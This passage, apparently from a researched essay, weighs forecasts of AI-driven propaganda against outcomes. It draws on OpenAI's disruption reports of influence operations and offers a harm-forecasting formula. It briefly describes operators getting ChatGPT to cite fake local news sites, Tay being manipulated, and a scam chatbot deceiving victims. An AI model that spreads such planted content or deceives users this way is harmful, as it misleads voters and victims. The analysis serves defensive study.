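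In a 2025 reply to the sceptics, Daepp and colleagues agreed that hidden deepfakes were rarer than many people had expected, but disagreed about why. Simon's group and Kapoor and Narayanan had emphasized quality, cost and distribution, but the political consultants and influencers whom Daepp and colleagues studied mostly feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations, so they made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone.

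In the United States, a fake telephone message in Joe Biden's voice in January 2024 cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, according to PolitiFact. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

If Daepp and colleagues are right, the sceptics' forecast may fail for operators with no reputation to protect. A consultant with clients has a lot to lose, but whoever revived the Ashland Daily Tidings has stayed anonymous and lost only some advertising. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, still call the current concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence" and recommend worrying more about humans.

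### What AI companies have found

AI companies can see some of what propagandists do with their models. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, to rate from 1 to 6 how far the operations it finds have spread. Operations in category 1 stay on one platform, those in category 3 show some sign of reaching real audiences on several platforms, and those in category 4 reach mainstream media.

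| Operation | Reported | Rating | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News | October 2024 | 3 | Apparent partnerships to share its content |
| Nine-emdash Line | October 2025 | 2 | Many comments, hardly any response |
| Trolling Stone | February 2026 | Low 4 | Articles on Argentine news sites |
| No Bell | February 2026 | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | 1 | Posts on one platform |
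| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Low 3 | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Bogus Bylines | October 2026 | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Dark Clark | October 2026 | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |

Trolling Stone came closest to fake local news. It defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the operators generated short articles about ordinary Argentine news for six Facebook pages that posed as news outlets. They created all six within two days and ran some from Armenia, Uruguay and Pakistan. The pages typically had a few hundred followers and drew fewer than ten reactions per post. The operation received its rating because real news sites in Argentina published some of its articles.

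No Bell, which probably originated in Russia, had the same result in Africa. Three of its Facebook pages had almost no followers, but news sites there published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who does not seem to exist. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles.

OpenAI, which had held back GPT-2 partly over concerns about fake news, also compared posts from the same AI-generated batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting account probably mattered more than the use of AI.

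OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes the two highest-rated operations. Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation, invented at least seven journalists and pitched their articles to small and medium-sized outlets. Dark Clark, a Russian operation, ran a think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. It also made fake recordings, including one in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company supposedly said the government was about to cut off La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

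People did much of Dark Clark's work. The think tank had employees in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their own research, Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

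Goldstein and colleagues had expected roughly the opposite, that language models would remove the need to copy articles or hire real people. They described how one earlier Russian front was exposed because its invented journalists plagiarized each other, and another because the freelancers it hired began to look into their employer. Yet the operation with OpenAI's highest rating hired real people, and another Russian front still copied articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes that front, a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. Of 36 articles that investigators sampled from its website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that promoted the site.

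All four operations that reached category 4 or higher got their stories into real news outlets or drew a public response from them. NPR reported that campaigns aimed at established media seemed to reach more people than those built on fake accounts. When an editor at an established outlet accepts an article, it reaches an existing audience that a fake newspaper lacks.

These ratings cover only operations that use OpenAI's models and that OpenAI catches, so Storm-1516 would have largely dropped out of its view after moving to its own servers. The scale also measures how far a story travels, not how many people read or believe it. The Iranian articles received a 4, but Johnson reports that they often drew few comments or reactions.

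OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how these reports look, since low ratings reassure the public and each exposed operation shows that the company is watching. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also covers influence operations, but the company chose the most notable and novel cases it found, so those cases don't show what a typical operation achieves.

The ratings rose in 2026, but eight operations are too few to establish a trend, and the lowest rating in the table is also from that year.

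### Predictions against outcomes

| Subject | What they expected | Who expected it | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Propaganda on a larger scale | Zellers and colleagues | Borne out | NewsGuard's list of AI content farms grew from 49 to 3,006, though its partisan list barely changed |
| Cost | Cheaper campaigns | Solaiman and colleagues | Borne out | The text of an article fell from dollars to a fraction of a cent, except where templates were already cheap |
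| Variety of text | New wording in place of copied text | Goldstein and colleagues | Borne out | Searches for snippets found the sources of DC Weekly's copied articles but not of its reworded ones |
| Detection | Propaganda that is harder to discover | Goldstein and colleagues | Not borne out for networks | Investigators linked 37 sites to each other about a month after their launch |
| Audience | No "misinformation apocalypse" | Kapoor and Narayanan | Borne out up to 2024 | AI-generated sites drew a small fraction of visits to untrustworthy sites |
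| Persuasion | Better messages than propagandists unfamiliar with their audience could write | Goldstein and colleagues | Unmeasured | The DC Weekly survey compared AI text with articles by fluent writers |
| Kind of actor | More propagandists, of more kinds | Goldstein and colleagues | Borne out for advertising operators | One engineer could run 355 newsletters, but nobody has counted the political operators |
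| Route to readers | Chatbots run by propagandists | Goldstein and colleagues | Not borne out | In NPR's test, ordinary ChatGPT cited the fake sites |

The result for detection is the least secure, because it rests entirely on operations that somebody discovered.

DC Weekly's articles were about as convincing after the switch as before. This is weak evidence against the prediction about persuasion, because Goldstein and colleagues were comparing a language model with a propagandist who doesn't know the target's language or culture. A fairer test would compare articles from something like Storm-1516's site in Swahili with the best that its operators could have written themselves.

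Propagandists don't seem to have made much use of personal chatbots, but scammers have. OpenAI found a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men and had an AI chatbot pose as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot passed the men on to human staff and automated messages on Telegram. A scammer can earn thousands of dollars from one victim, which pays for a long conversation, while a campaign gains at most one vote from each person it persuades.

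Most of these predictions also gave no date or amount, so high scores in the table partly reflect vagueness. A forecast that more propagandists will appear, for example, comes true if even one more does, and without a deadline it can't be proven wrong. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that their projections of the technology were not "explicit forecasts".

### Forecasting harm as a chain

Goldstein and colleagues divided an AI propaganda campaign into four requirements. Someone has to build a suitable model, the propagandist needs access to it, the text has to reach people, and it has to affect them. They used these stages to organize possible defences. A similar chain with numbers attached can produce a forecast:

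*H* = *N* × *m* × *r* × *b* × *c*

- *H* is the total harm
- *N* is the number of attempts, such as the number of fake news operations
- *m* is the output of each attempt, in articles
- *r* is the average number of readings per article, which for most articles amounts to a small chance of reaching one person
- *b* is the chance that a reader believes the article
- *c* is the consequence of each belief, such as the chance that it changes a vote

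The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty operators each publish 1,000 articles before an election, and each article gets five readings on average. Then a language model lets them publish ten times as many articles. In the middle column, the average number of readings per article falls to a tenth because the same readers are spread over more articles. In the last column, it falls only by half.

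| Step | Before | Output up tenfold, reach down tenfold | Output up tenfold, reach down by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Articles per attempt | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings per article | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total readings | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of belief | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a belief changes a vote | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Votes changed | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

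In the middle column, the model lets each operator write ten times as much but does not increase their effect on votes. Someone who tested only how many articles the model can write would overestimate its effect on votes by a factor of ten.

The result depends on how quickly reach falls as output rises. If multiplying the output by *k* divides the reach per article by *k* to the power *a*, the total harm changes by a factor of

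*k*^(1 − *a*)

With ten times the output, the harm stays the same if *a* is 1, rises about 3.2-fold if *a* is 0.5, and rises tenfold if *a* is 0.

The value of *a* probably varies widely between routes. A partisan network with a fixed advertising budget can buy the same number of impressions however many articles it has, so *a* is close to 1. In Google Discover, each new article is another chance to reach an enormous audience, so *a* may be close to 0 until the feed fills up or Google intervenes. Cheaper text should therefore help a publisher seeking hits in Discover much more than a network such as Courier Newsroom, which depends on Facebook advertisements.

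The sceptics' case rests largely on distribution. A former technology company employee similarly argues in the Integrity Institute's *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that AI makes false content easier to create, while the systems that spread it have changed little. That could change as AI does more of the distribution. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage interactions there automatically. Such help could raise both the number of attempts and the reach of each article, and those gains would multiply.

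The method is much better at comparing two situations than at predicting a total. If each of the five estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the total could easily be wrong by a factor of about 12. In a comparison, any estimate that is the same in both situations cancels out, so the example gives the same ratio whether 2% or 0.2% of believers change their vote.

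A more serious weakness is that forecasters can only include the routes to readers they have thought of. Each route needs its own chain, and the total harm is the sum across all routes. The Kalamazoo Beacon had 16 stories and probably few visitors, so a chain based on website visits would put its effect near zero. But when ChatGPT cites the Beacon, the site's reach depends on how many people ask about the race. One page can then supply any number of answers, so publishing more pages isn't the main way to reach more people.

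Goldstein and colleagues came close to predicting this. They wrote that propagandists might be able to manipulate "innocuous" chatbots run by other people. Their examples were Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users taught to post offensive messages in 2016, and research on corrupting a model's training. But the operator behind the Beacon needed only pages that ChatGPT could find. A forecaster working in January 2023 would probably have left this route out or given it a very low probability.

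One partial remedy is to find the step that currently limits the harm and ask what popular product might let an operator skip it. For fake local news sites, that step was attracting visitors, which is unnecessary when an assistant reads websites for its users. Forecasters could have asked this without knowing which product would succeed.

### Whether defences or delay explain the low harm

The case for the sceptics depends on the assumption that harm has stayed low because cheap text doesn't matter much. Harm may instead have stayed low because companies acted on the warnings, or because it has not happened yet.

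AI companies' own restrictions probably explain little of it. ChatGPT refused when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI found that the user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen users switch to open-source models when its safeguards became too inconvenient. Mali's government, which had used Claude for a surveillance system, ended up running the system locally on other models. Storm-1516 also kept growing after it moved away from OpenAI's models.

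Defences on the platforms that distribute articles may have done more. Meta removed No Bell's Facebook pages, and Google took National Today's local section out of its search results. Facebook also sends far fewer people to untrustworthy sites than it did in 2016. If such measures are holding *r* down, harm is low now but could rise if a platform relaxes its rules, because operators already have a huge supply of articles. A forecaster who used the chain and treated today's reach as a fixed fact about readers would then underestimate the danger.

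Fake local news sites had tiny audiences in 2020, before anyone had built defences against AI text. This suggests readers' lack of interest was already limiting them.

The possibility that the predicted effects are only delayed is harder to dismiss. In November 2019 OpenAI could find almost no misuse of GPT-2, but it would have been premature to declare the danger over then. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that building such tools into a working operation is slow. DC Weekly adopted a language model about ten months after ChatGPT's release, and Prism launched more than two and a half years after that. The best audience data end in 2024, before most people could have received election advice from an assistant that searches the web.

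New data could help distinguish between these explanations. If platform defences are responsible, fake local news sites should do best in languages and on services where enforcement is weak. If the harm is only delayed, data from a browsing panel during the 2028 American election should show a clear rise in visits to the sites, or records from AI companies should show assistants citing them to many voters. If neither happens by then, six years after ChatGPT's release, delay will be a much less plausible explanation for the failed forecasts.
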